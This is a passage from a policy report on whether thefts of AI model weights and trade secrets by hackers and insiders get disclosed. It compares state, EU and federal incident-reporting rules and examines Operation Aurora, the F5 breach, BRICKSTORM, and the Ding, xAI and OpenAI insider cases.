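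New York originally chose a broader rule. According to the National Law Review, the RAISE Act as the governor signed it in December 2025 would have required developers to report theft of weights, or unauthorised access to them, if it gave "demonstrable evidence of increased risk of critical harm", even if nobody had been hurt. But the governor had negotiated an amendment with lawmakers, who took it up in January 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) recounts. Wikipedia's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* summarises the amended act as counting unauthorised access to weights only if it results in death or injury. New York kept a shorter reporting deadline than California's. The reporting period starts as soon as the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency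 and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The European Union comes closer to requiring companies to report thefts that harm no one. Under the safety and security chapter of its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), developers who sign the code must report serious incidents, including a "serious cybersecurity breach", according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The theft of a leading model's weights would very likely qualify, whether or not anyone was hurt. But the law firm Latham & Watkins complains in *EU AI Act* that the code's criteria for reporting serious incidents are unclear, which gives companies some leeway. The code is also optional. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act in other ways, and the European Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin only in August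 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The White House's AI Action Plan calls for a centre through which companies and agencies would share intelligence about threats to AI, according to ML Strategies' *NY Enacts RAISE Act Amid Federal AI Security Push* (2026). Such a centre could have given OpenAI a discreet way to warn other developers, but sharing intelligence is different from being required to report a breach.

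Two bills in Congress would create that duty. Representative Jay Obernolte's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), adopts most of California's definition of a critical safety incident but drops the references to death and injury, so developers would have to report any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights. The penalty would be up to $1 million for each day that a developer failed to comply. Representative Nathaniel Moran's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would also cover attempted thefts that had a credible prospect of success. It addresses the fear of lawsuits by preventing anyone from using a company's report as evidence against it. If Congress does not pass the bills before its term ends in January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

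| Rule | Must a developer report a weight theft that has hurt nobody? | Who receives the report | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | No | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| RAISE Act (New York), from 1 January 2027 | No | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | The office's annual reports on AI safety |
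| EU code of practice, for companies that sign it | Very likely | The EU's AI Office | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | No automatic publication |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | 72 hours; 24 hours to police if lives are at imminent risk | Nothing directly; Congress and the president get an anonymised yearly report |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Yes, for models that the Commerce Department designates | Secretary of Commerce | 7 days, or sooner if serious harm is imminent | Nothing; congressional leaders are briefed |

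Under all five rules, the report goes to officials, and the public sees a summary at most. California exempts developers' reports from its public records law, and its yearly summary must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or security. Only a handful of companies train models of this size, so even an anonymous account of a weight theft could identify the victim, which would give officials a reason to describe the theft vaguely.

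The 2023 breach would probably still have stayed secret. The hacker took discussions about technology but did not reach the weights, so the two state laws and the FRONTIER Act would not cover it. Moran's bill defines weights more broadly, to include any internal material sufficient to reproduce a model, but forum posts would rarely be enough. OpenAI might have had to report the breach to the EU if it had signed the code and considered the breach serious. But its executives thought the breach too minor to report to the FBI, so they might well have decided it was not serious.

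SB 53 gives some employees a way to tell the state about dangers, which someone with Aschenbrenner's worries might now use. The state attorney general may pass such reports to lawmakers, the governor or the federal government, but the reports are also exempt from the public records law.

### Insiders and hackers under the same rules

None of the five rules sets a different reporting duty for theft by insiders, and they mention insiders only when dealing with prevention. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from "internal or external parties", and New York's act uses the same language for these published plans. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the EU code requires companies to run background checks on employees and contractors who could read or alter unreleased weights, and to train staff to recognise insider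 threats.

Even so, the same wording can affect hackers and insiders differently. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have to report a hacker who gained access to the weights, even if the hacker copied nothing. An engineer with permission to read the weights could open them while planning to steal them, and the developer would have nothing to report until the engineer altered or removed them. A count based on these reports would include hackers who got in but failed to steal the weights, but would leave out insiders who gave up or whom the company stopped in time. Moran's bill would reduce this imbalance because it covers credible attempts by anyone.

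All of these duties also depend on the developer noticing the theft. In the illustrative example from the start of this report, hackers stole weights 10 times and insiders 5 times. Suppose a law made every company disclose every theft whose route it had established. The share of thefts on the record would rise from 10% to 20% (0.25 × 0.8) for hackers and from 60% to 75% for insiders. The expected record would show 2 thefts by hackers and 3.75 by insiders. That is closer to the truth than the 1 and 3 expected without the law, but it still puts insiders ahead, even though hackers committed twice as many thefts.

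An official count of incidents would help only if officials recorded whether an insider or a hacker was responsible. California's reporting form must ask for the date, a short description of the incident, the reasons it qualifies for reporting, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model, but it need not ask whether the thief was an employee. Moran's bill would require developers to identify any known or suspected attacker and the method of attack, the information needed to compare insiders with hackers, but it would exempt those reports from public disclosure.

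## State intrusions at Google in 2010 and F5 in 2025

OpenAI kept quiet about its 2023 breach partly because it believed the hacker was a private individual. In 2010, Google announced a break-in that looked like the work of a foreign state, but it did not say what software it had lost. F5, whose equipment manages and protects traffic to websites, announced a break-in in 2025 that also looked like the work of a foreign state, but it did not say when or how the intruder got in.

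### Operation Aurora

Google's monitoring system detected the break-in in December 2009, according to an extract from Steven Levy's history of the company in Fortune (2011). On 12 January 2010, Google announced in *A new approach to China* (2010) that attackers operating from China had stolen some of its intellectual property. Its investigators had also found similar attacks on at least twenty other large companies, in fields from finance to chemicals, and were notifying them. The campaign became known as Operation Aurora.

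Google had reasons for going public that few other victims shared. It thought a main aim of the attackers was to read the email of Chinese human rights activists, and it tied the attack to a wider debate about free speech. In the same post, it said it would stop censoring its Chinese search results. Levy writes that co-founder Sergey Brin pushed for that change and prevailed over the chief executive, Eric Schmidt, who opposed it. A chemical company robbed by the same intruders would have lacked these reasons to disclose the theft and would still have had the usual commercial reasons to keep quiet.

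Google was much less open about what the intruders took. In April, Markoff (2010) reported in *Cyberattack on Google Said to Hit Password System* that they had stolen the software behind Gaia, the system that checked the passwords of millions of Google users, though apparently not the passwords themselves. The source was an anonymous person with direct knowledge of the investigation. Google had briefed the Senate Intelligence Committee in a classified session in March, reportedly without describing the stolen software.

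The Japan Times (2013) reported that the hackers had also reached a database of court orders for surveillance of suspects, some of whom used Gmail. Beijing could have used the orders to identify which of its agents American investigators were watching, although it is unclear how much the hackers learned. The public heard of the break-in within a month, of the stolen password software after four months and of the surveillance database after more than three years. The last two facts came out only because people with inside knowledge talked to reporters.

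### How many victims came forward

Counts of Aurora's victims vary. Google (2010) said in March that the attackers had hit "more than twenty other U.S. companies." The Washington Post's *Google China cyberattack part of vast espionage campaign, experts say* reported a total of at least 34, citing congressional and industry sources. Stamos (2010), whose security firm worked for several of the victims, wrote in *“Aurora” Response Recommendations* that Google had notified more than 30 companies and that the attackers might have targeted over 100, but cautioned that it was hard to tell how closely the attackers of this larger group were related to Google's.

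Few of these companies identified themselves. *Other Targets In Google Cyber Attack Surface* (Claburn, 2010) reports that Adobe disclosed an attack on the same day Google did, and that Adobe said it had made the decision on its own. CRN's *Rackspace Server Also Hit In Google Attack* reported that Rackspace, a web-hosting company, said attackers had compromised one of its servers. Markoff's source said the thieves had sent Google's software to Rackspace's computers, so they may have targeted the company only to use its computers as an intermediate stop for the stolen software. Juniper Networks, which makes network equipment, also said it was a victim, as *Juniper confirms cyber attack after Google case* (Ando and Finkle) reported.

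Two other companies are doubtful cases. Claburn lists the security company Symantec among those that acknowledged being targets, but in the statement quoted in IT World Canada's *Juniper, Symantec investigating after Google attack*, Symantec said little more than that it was investigating this threat as it did all threats. Intel disclosed a "sophisticated" attack in a securities filing, but its spokesman told reporters that "the only connection is timing", according to The Independent. The Post also named Yahoo, Dow Chemical and Northrop Grumman. Northrop declined to comment, and the other two did not answer Claburn's questions.

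If there were 33 victims besides Google, and only Adobe, Rackspace and Juniper disclosed that they had been attacked, the disclosure rate was 3 / 33, or about 9%. Other defensible ways of counting give considerably different rates.

| Companies counted as coming forward | Share of 20 others | Share of 33 others | Share of 100 others |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Adobe and Intel | 10% | 6% | 2% |
| Adobe, Rackspace and Juniper | 15% | 9% | 3% |
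| All of these, plus Symantec | 25% | 15% | 5% |

The first row is based on a New York Times article, *Some Victims of Online Hacking Edge Into the Light* (2013), which reported that only Intel and Adobe, out of two dozen companies, had come forward. Even at the highest figure, three quarters of the victims did not come forward. Some of them may have had little to disclose, because a company can be a target without losing anything. The disclosure rate among companies that lost valuable files could therefore be higher.

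Aurora is useful because investigators counted the victims first, including companies that never publicly identified themselves, whereas Amir and colleagues could study only attacks that had become public. The 9% figure still covers only the decision to disclose, which is one of the five steps from a theft to the public record. It also leaves out any victims that investigators had not connected to the campaign.

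The illustrative example at the start of this report assumed that half of the hackers' thefts that reached this step became public. Using 9% instead lowers the chance that a theft by hackers becomes public from 10% to 1.8%, so ten such thefts would produce an expected 0.18 public cases. This doesn't show how far the public record is skewed towards insiders, because Aurora provides no comparable rate for insider thefts.

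The companies' decisions to disclose were also linked. Rackspace, Juniper and Intel all spoke after Google had. In 2013, when Twitter, Facebook and Apple all admitted to attacks within a few weeks, Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, described a "hide in the noise" effect, in which each announcement looks less embarrassing among many. Without Google's quarrel over censorship, the public might never have heard of any Aurora victims. The number of known hacks can therefore jump because one company decides to disclose.

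Detection was also linked across the victims. Many seem to have learned of the attack only because Google told them, and investigators at one well-known Silicon Valley company found signs of intrusions going back more than two years. If Google had missed the attack, some of the others might have remained unaware of it.

A tally of incidents could count Aurora as one campaign, four named victims or 34 intrusions, so the same evidence could add 1, 4 or 34 cases to the hacking total. Insider cases seldom raise this problem because a dishonest employee usually steals from a single employer.

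### Google's inquiry into its own staff

Within a week of the announcement, two sources told Reuters that Google was investigating whether employees had helped the attackers, in a story The Independent carried as *Google probing possible inside help on attack* (2010). AFP's *Google suspects hacking by China staff* (2010) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Google had cut off some of its roughly 700 employees in China from its internal network during the investigation. It was not clear whether Google had any evidence against those employees.

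The later accounts mention no accomplice. According to Markoff's source, the theft began when an employee in China received an instant message, clicked on a link and "inadvertently" let the intruders into the employee's computer. The intruders then reached the computers of software developers at Google's headquarters in California. Levy's extract doesn't mention an insider either. Google does not seem to have published a conclusion about whether an insider helped.

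Aurora at Google was probably an outside intrusion that began by deceiving an employee. It could still count as an insider case under the official US definition of an insider threat, which includes people who cause harm "unwittingly". The evidence also doesn't entirely rule out an accomplice. The intruders seemed to know the names of Gaia's developers, which someone at Google could have supplied, but they could also have found them in an internal staff directory they had access to. An employee who clicks on a link for money leaves the same technical traces as one who clicks by mistake. Investigators would need evidence of payments, messages or a confession to tell the two apart, and the public does not know whether Google looked for such evidence or what it found.

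### F5 and the securities rule

In 2010, listed American companies had few clear instructions about disclosing cyberattacks. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, issued guidance in October 2011. But Jacob Olcott, who had managed a Senate investigation of the subject, told the Times in 2013 that there had not been "an abundance of reporting" since then. The SEC adopted a binding rule in 2023.

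Under that rule, a listed company must file an Item 1.05 notice on Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that a cyber incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The four days run from that decision rather than from the discovery, but the company may not delay the decision unreasonably. The notice must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely effect on the business. The rule covers unauthorised activity on a company's systems, so it can apply to theft by an employee as well as to a hack.

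The Attorney General can postpone the notice if publishing it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first postponement can last up to 30 days and a second up to another 30. In extraordinary circumstances, the Attorney General can add a final 60 days on national-security grounds, for a total of 120. Any longer delay needs the SEC's consent, so the Attorney General alone cannot use this rule to keep a reportable incident secret indefinitely. An AI company with no publicly traded securities would generally have no duty to file.

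F5's *Form 8-K* (2025) shows how the rule worked in a theft of source code:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Not public | The intruder enters F5's systems |
| 9 August 2025 | F5 learns of the intrusion |
| 12 September 2025 | The Justice Department decides that a delay is warranted |
| 15 October 2025 | F5 files its notice |

F5 disclosed the intrusion publicly 67 days after learning of it and 33 days after the Justice Department's decision. F5 did not state in the filing when it judged the incident material. If the department granted a single 30-day postponement, the notice was originally due no earlier than 15 September, so F5 would have judged the incident material on or after 9 September, at least a month after discovering it.

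The intruder took parts of the source code for BIG-IP, one of F5's main product lines, and information about undisclosed flaws that F5 was still working on. Some of the stolen files described how a small percentage of customers had set up their equipment. F5 said it knew of no critical undisclosed flaws and had no evidence that the intruder had altered its code. Outside security firms supported its assessment of the code.

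F5 blamed a "highly sophisticated nation-state threat actor" but named no country. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reported in a client alert that the suspect was an espionage group based in China. F5 described the access as "long-term" without saying how long it lasted. It said that it had "learned" of the intrusion, but not whether its own staff noticed it or someone else told them.

The most important omission from F5's notice, for comparing hackers with insiders, is how the intruder got in. Anyone relying on the notice would classify the case as hacking, probably correctly, but an outsider couldn't use it to check whether the intruder exploited a software flaw, a stolen password or a paid employee. The rule doesn't require companies to publish that kind of technical detail.

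The case is also encouraging because the public heard about the theft within about two months, even though source code, like model weights, is an internal asset whose theft customers would not notice. But disclosure depended on F5's judgment of what was material. F5 filed the notice while stating that the incident had not had a material impact on its operations and that it was still assessing the financial effects. Another company might have treated the same facts as a reason to wait.

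### Why governments hide or publicise intrusions

F5 did not explain why the Justice Department wanted a delay. F5 probably needed time to repair the flaws described in the stolen files before other hackers learned of them. Secrecy protected F5's customers for a while, but after that a public warning protected them better. On the day F5 filed, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ordered federal agencies to check their F5 equipment, according to a letter from the Senate HELP Committee to the company.

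The Aurora intrusion at Google shows that officials can hold evidence about an attacker that never appears in their public statements. Weintraub (2010), in *Wikileaks*, describes a US diplomatic cable in which a Chinese contact told the American embassy in Beijing that China's Politburo had directed the intrusion. The contact spoke to the embassy in January 2010, the same month the State Department publicly asked China for an explanation. One person's word does not prove that the Politburo was responsible, and publishing the claim could have exposed the contact. It came out in November only because WikiLeaks obtained the cables.

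Investigators may also want to keep watching an intruder. *Hackers in China Attacked The Times for Last 4 Months* (Perlroth, 2013) recounts that The New York Times and its security consultants secretly tracked hackers inside the newspaper's network to learn their methods, and published the story only after expelling them. A counterintelligence agency has even more to gain from waiting, since the intruder may lead it to other victims. Publicity about the surveillance database at Google might have prompted Chinese agents to abandon accounts that the FBI was monitoring.

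A government that wants another country's cooperation on something else may also prefer to complain about an intrusion in private. Google's accusations became a significant source of tension between the United States and China, and Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, called for a "transparent" Chinese inquiry.

There are also good reasons for publicity. Adam Segal, in Foreign Policy's *The People's Republic of Hacking* (2013), suggested financial sanctions or visa restrictions on identified hackers, which are hard to impose without naming someone. Officials also want victims to warn each other. In February 2013 several senior Obama administration officials urged companies to come forward, and Lanny Breuer, head of the Justice Department's criminal division, said that worries about shareholders were holding them back. In 2025, however, the same department delayed public disclosure of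 the F5 intrusion.

These motives probably affect the disclosure of hacks and insider recruitment differently, even when the same state is behind both. A warning about a hack is immediately useful because once investigators identify malware at one company, hundreds of others can search for it. News that a foreign service has recruited an engineer at one laboratory gives other laboratories less to search for, and a spy who doesn't know that the authorities are watching may lead them to a handler. A government would therefore be more willing to announce a state's hack than its recruited insider, at least until it makes an arrest. This argument is based on incentives and can't be tested without a count of secret cases, which doesn't exist.

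### BRICKSTORM and the missing logs

In September 2025, while F5's disclosure was on hold, Google published *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025), a report on intrusions at unnamed American law firms, technology companies and other businesses. Google's security consultants had been investigating the intrusions since March, and Yoder and colleagues attributed them to groups with suspected links to China. The intruders installed BRICKSTORM, a backdoor (a hidden program that let them return at will), on network devices that can't run ordinary security software. They went undetected for an average of 393 days.

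In many cases, the investigators could not establish how the intruders first got in, because the victims no longer had the logs from that time. Google's *M-Trends 2026*, a later report on the intrusions its consultants handle, describes 90 days as a standard period for keeping logs. If a company with that policy discovers an intruder on day 393, it no longer has logs from the first 303 days, including the day of entry. Yoder and colleagues confirmed a zero-day in at least one case. In several others, they found early activity on devices at the edge of the victim's network but no definitive proof of how the intruder got in.

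The gap matters because the intruders often used valid passwords. In multiple cases they logged in to a company's internal code store with legitimate credentials and downloaded whole collections of code. Yoder and colleagues think malware probably captured some of the passwords the intruders used elsewhere in these networks, and nothing in their report suggests that employees were bribed. But if an employee had sold the intruders their first password, the evidence could have been lost when the logs expired. Investigators can be confident that a foreign group was inside a network and still not know whether an employee helped it get in.

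In several cases the intruders had already deleted BRICKSTORM and investigators found it only in old backups, so a victim without backups from the right period might have found nothing. At another company, the intruder installed a new copy after the investigation had begun and set it to stay silent until a date months later. Anyone who checked the network before then could have concluded that the intruder had gone.

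The list of victims is likely to grow. Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years* reported that Google expected companies to keep finding traces of the campaign for at least two more years. CyberScoop reported that officials had only limited visibility into Chinese intrusions of this kind, which date back to at least 2022.

### What an average of 393 days leaves out

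The average dwell time covers only discovered intrusions. It leaves out intruders who are still inside, because their dwell time isn't final yet, and it will never include those who left unnoticed. If ten discovered intrusions average 393 days, there could be ten or a thousand others that nobody discovered.

Long dwell times cannot be used to show that detection is poor or to estimate how many intrusions remain hidden. Suppose, for example, that every intruder stays for 800 days and then leaves without a trace, and that the victim has the same small chance of discovering the intruder on each of those days.

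| Chance of discovery each day | Share of intrusions ever discovered | Average dwell time of those discovered |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1,000 | 55% | 348 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7.7% | 395 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.8% | 400 days |

The share of intrusions discovered falls from more than half to less than one in a hundred, while the average dwell time rises by only 52 days. When discovery is rare, it is almost equally likely to happen on any day of the stay, so the average approaches the midpoint, 400 days. Victims could therefore be discovering one intrusion in 13 or one in 125, and the average would be close to 393 days in both cases. To tell which, an analyst would need to know how long undiscovered intruders stay, which nobody has observed.

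Better detection can even raise the average dwell time, because it can uncover old intrusions. For example, companies that use Google's tool for finding BRICKSTORM may discover intruders who arrived years ago.

A thief who wants model weights may not need to stay long. Markoff's source said the raid on Gaia took less than two days. If an intruder copied a model that quickly, deleted the malware and left, a company that kept its logs for 90 days would have that long to notice before the record of the theft began to disappear.

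## Insider cases at Google, xAI and OpenAI that reached the courts

In many of the BRICKSTORM intrusions, investigators never established how the hackers got in. Far more is public about Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer whom a US grand jury indicted in March 2024. Court papers give the day he started copying files, the program he used to disguise them and the promise he signed when Google questioned him. In two later US cases, Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, and prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device. Only Ding's case has led to a conviction, and no court has found that any of the three engineers took model weights.

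### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software that helped the chips in its data centres run AI models efficiently. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. Google monitored and logged certain transfers out of its network. Ding copied the files' contents into Apple Notes on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded those, which prosecutors said helped him avoid immediate detection.

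The files Ding took described Google's AI chips and the software that coordinates thousands of them, not model weights. His method of putting text into a notes program would hardly have worked for the terabytes of numbers in a leading model, so his success doesn't show that an engineer could take a model as quietly.

While he was copying, Ding was building a career in China. In June 2022 the head of a start-up there offered to make him chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month, and by May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan. He did not tell Google about the offer or the company. At one point, while he was in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office entrance so that he appeared to be at work.

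Google discovered the copying in two stages:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023 | Ding uploads more than 500 files to a personal account |
| 2 December 2023 | He uploads more files to a second account, and Google notices within days |
| 8 December 2023 | He tells an investigator that he wanted evidence of his own work, and signs a statement that he has destroyed all his copies |
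| 26 December 2023 | He resigns |
| About 29 December 2023 | Google learns that he has pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing, checks his past network activity and finds the earlier uploads |
| 6 January 2024 | The FBI searches his home |
| 6 March 2024 | The FBI arrests him, and the case becomes public |

Google found the main theft 587 days after it began and 241 days after the last of the early uploads. The hackers in the BRICKSTORM campaign went undetected for an average of 393 days. The Google case shows that an employee can go unnoticed for as long as a skilled intruder, even at a company with Google's resources, but a single case can't show that insiders generally stay hidden longer. The public learned of the theft 68 days after Google did, almost exactly as long as F5 took to announce that it had been hacked.

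Google's monitoring caught the December upload but did not by itself lead the company to the earlier ones. Ding kept his job and laptop for three more weeks. According to the Justice Department's account of the trial, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, so he did this after signing the statement that he had destroyed his copies.

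News of Ding's pitch in Beijing led Google to discover the rest of what he had done. The indictment does not explain how Google heard about the pitch. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Department official, told The Wire China that other cases show similar behaviour, though not so blatantly, and that Ding had gone on "a marketing spree". An engineer who took the same files and told nobody would have given Google no such lead. Like the people who posted NovelAI's model and LLaMA, Ding helped reveal his own conduct.

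Companies rarely publish this much about their own failures. A press release would be unlikely to mention that an employee had used a notes program to get hundreds of files past the company's monitoring, or that a colleague had faked his attendance. Such details come out in trade-secret prosecutions because information counts as a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to protect it, so prosecutors have to describe those measures. Ding's indictment covers Google's guards, cameras and badge readers, its logs of file transfers, and a system that raised an alert when an employee logged in from one place and badged in at another. F5's notice to investors, by contrast, did not explain how the intruder got in.

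The size of the theft from Google took years to emerge. The first indictment alleged the theft of more than 500 files. A year later, the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National in Relation to Alleged Plan* raised the number to more than 1,000. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports that by the trial, the government counted 1,255 documents and an estimated 14,000 pages. The jury had to consider only a little over 100 of those documents.

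### What the jury and the judge decided

On 29 January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. His lawyers had argued that he never used the files. One told the jury that Ding had seemed for months to be planning things he never did, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The Justice Department called the verdict the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

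That description lasted less than seven months. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that prosecutors had not presented enough evidence of this and acquitted Ding on all seven espionage counts. Ding had uploaded the files by spring 2023, but the evidence that he hoped to work with Chinese state bodies dated from that autumn. Prosecutors answered that the theft had continued until he downloaded the files in December, but Chhabria told them at a hearing that he did not think they had made that argument to the jury. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria's conclusion that Ding had at most "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

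Ding's seven convictions for stealing trade secrets stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced him to a year in prison less one day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

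Ding's case would have appeared on a list of state espionage cases compiled in spring 2026, but not on one based on convictions in force that autumn. It would have belonged on a list of insider thefts at either time. Court records are therefore better evidence that an employee took files than of whom he took them for. The acquittal means that prosecutors did not prove the link to the Chinese state beyond reasonable doubt, a higher standard than an intelligence analyst would apply. It doesn't rule out that Chinese officials were interested in Ding's work.

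### xAI's suit against Xuechen Li

Li's case began as a private lawsuit. xAI's *Complaint* (2025), filed on 28 August 2025, accuses him of misappropriating trade secrets about its chatbot, Grok, breaking his confidentiality agreement, violating a California law on computer access, and committing fraud. xAI alleged that Li, one of its first engineers, sold about $7 million of company shares, resigned three days later and planned to take the secrets to OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), xAI also said that when it confronted Li, he admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, to the theft and an attempt to cover his tracks. A written admission would be strong evidence, but this description of it comes from xAI, a party to the lawsuit.

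xAI also sued OpenAI and lost. In June 2026, Judge Rita Lin dismissed that case for the second time and did not allow xAI to file it again. Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) recounts that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to reveal confidential information, or that its engineers knew he might have done so. Asking a new employee to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, Lin reasoned, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Her ruling concerned OpenAI's conduct and did not settle whether Li took anything.

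The public knows about Li because xAI was willing to air its allegations in court. It had an unusually strong reason to sue because it believed its secrets were going to a direct competitor. If a former engineer had kept some files at home, a company might settle for a lawyer's letter and a promise to delete them. Victims of an unknown hacker have no obvious person to sue, so civil cases will involve insiders much more often than hackers. One alleged theft can also lead to two lawsuits, which someone compiling cases might mistakenly count as two thefts.

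### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, an OpenAI team that searches for surveillance equipment found a recording device in a conference room that executives used. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026) reports that someone had plugged it into the back of a television and hidden it behind a small piece of toilet paper. OpenAI said it used its own models to understand the device and identify the employee who had planted it a few days earlier.

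OpenAI called the FBI and agreed with it on when to dismiss the employee, an engineer who had joined in 2025. Although the company had restricted his access, he allegedly returned to the room on 5 October to look for the device, and a camera recorded him. According to the FBI, around the same day he left a bag containing a similar device, his wallet and his identification in another room. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, the day OpenAI fired him, and announced the case on 13 October.

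Prosecutors charged the OpenAI engineer with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. They did not charge him with stealing trade secrets. The Chinese news outlet Ifeng reported in November that he had pleaded not guilty. According to *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (Constantin, 2026), the material released by mid-October alleged no motive and no direction by a foreign government. The recordings were encrypted, and nothing released by then showed whether anyone had been able to read them.

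OpenAI stated that "at this time" it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. It made this statement less than two weeks after it found the device, and Ding's case is a reason to treat such early statements as provisional. When Google questioned Ding on 8 December 2023, it did not yet know about the 500 files he had taken earlier.

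The criminal complaint did not name the company, as Associated Press' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (2026) notes, but OpenAI identified itself. The public knew within 13 days, compared with about 15 months for OpenAI's 2023 breach. The faster disclosure may have had causes other than a greater willingness to reveal insider cases than hacks. Much else had changed in three years, including how seriously the government took AI security, and secrecy would have been hard to maintain once the FBI had arrested an employee.

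| Case | What a court has decided | What remains an allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Ding (criminal) | He stole seven categories of trade secrets; prosecutors did not prove that he intended to benefit China's government | Nothing central to the theft, though he is appealing |
| Li (civil) | xAI did not show that OpenAI induced him to reveal secrets | That he took secrets, and that he admitted it |
| OpenAI engineer (criminal) | No verdict | That he planted the device to record conversations |

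### Why insiders are easier to prosecute

Police can arrest an employee who is in the country, but they may have little time before the employee leaves. Ding had booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January 2024, and the FBI searched his home and took his passport the day before. The OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, three days after his arrest. Prosecutors cited the ticket in arguing that the court should keep the case secret until they had him in custody.

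Suspects who leave the country can appear in a count of people charged but not in a count of people convicted, as an older case at Twitter shows. The US Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged* describes charges against three men accused of giving Saudi Arabia private information about Twitter users. The department's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo* reports that in August 2022 a jury convicted one of them, a former employee whom agents had arrested in the United States. Prosecutors believed the other two were in Saudi Arabia, and neither stood trial with him.

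Foreign hackers usually work from abroad, where those two ended up. American prosecutors sometimes charge such hackers with little hope of arresting them, so a hack can enter the court record without a trial. But prosecutors first have to identify the intruder by name. A security firm that traces an attack to a group with suspected links to China has usually not identified a person whom a grand jury could indict.

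When the suspect is an employee, investigators often have a name first. Ding's uploads came from his own work account and laptop. He had signed an employment agreement promising not to keep or misuse confidential information, and he later signed the false statement about deleting it. Those signatures helped prosecutors show that he knew he was doing wrong. In the OpenAI case, the FBI says the engineer used his spouse's account to ask a chatbot about building and encrypting audio recorders, and used a workplace tool to look up where executives met.

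Google's logs also went back far enough for its investigators to see, in December 2023, uploads from May 2022. If Google had kept those logs for only 90 days, as many companies do, it would have had no record of any upload from the first series. There would probably still have been a case, because Ding had stored the files in a Google account that the FBI could search with a warrant. Investigators can get much less with a warrant when an intruder sends files to a rented server abroad.

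Prosecutors also need the employer's help. Google passed its findings to the FBI within days, according to The Wire China. A company that supports a prosecution will hand over logs, explain its technology to a jury, let its engineers testify and accept that defence lawyers will examine its security in public. Some companies will decide that a prosecution is not worth it, especially if the thief has already returned the files.

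### How prosecutors' priorities shape the count

Prosecutors can't pursue every dishonest employee, and their choices change with government policy. From 2018 to early 2022, the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, which gave priority to trade-secret theft and espionage linked to China. The department dropped the programme after critics argued that it cast suspicion on scientists because of their Chinese origins. Such prosecutions continued, including that of Ding, who began copying files about three months after the programme ended. Prosecutors coordinated the expanded charges against him through the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, a joint effort of the Justice and Commerce Departments to keep critical technology away from hostile states.

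In April 2025 Chhabria said he could not "shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a country other than China, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He had no way to test that suspicion, and at least one case counts against it. Anthony Levandowski took files from Google's self-driving car project and later worked for Uber. No foreign state was involved, yet he received a longer prison sentence than Ding, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. This one prosecution shows that charges don't require a foreign link, but it doesn't show whether a link makes them more likely.

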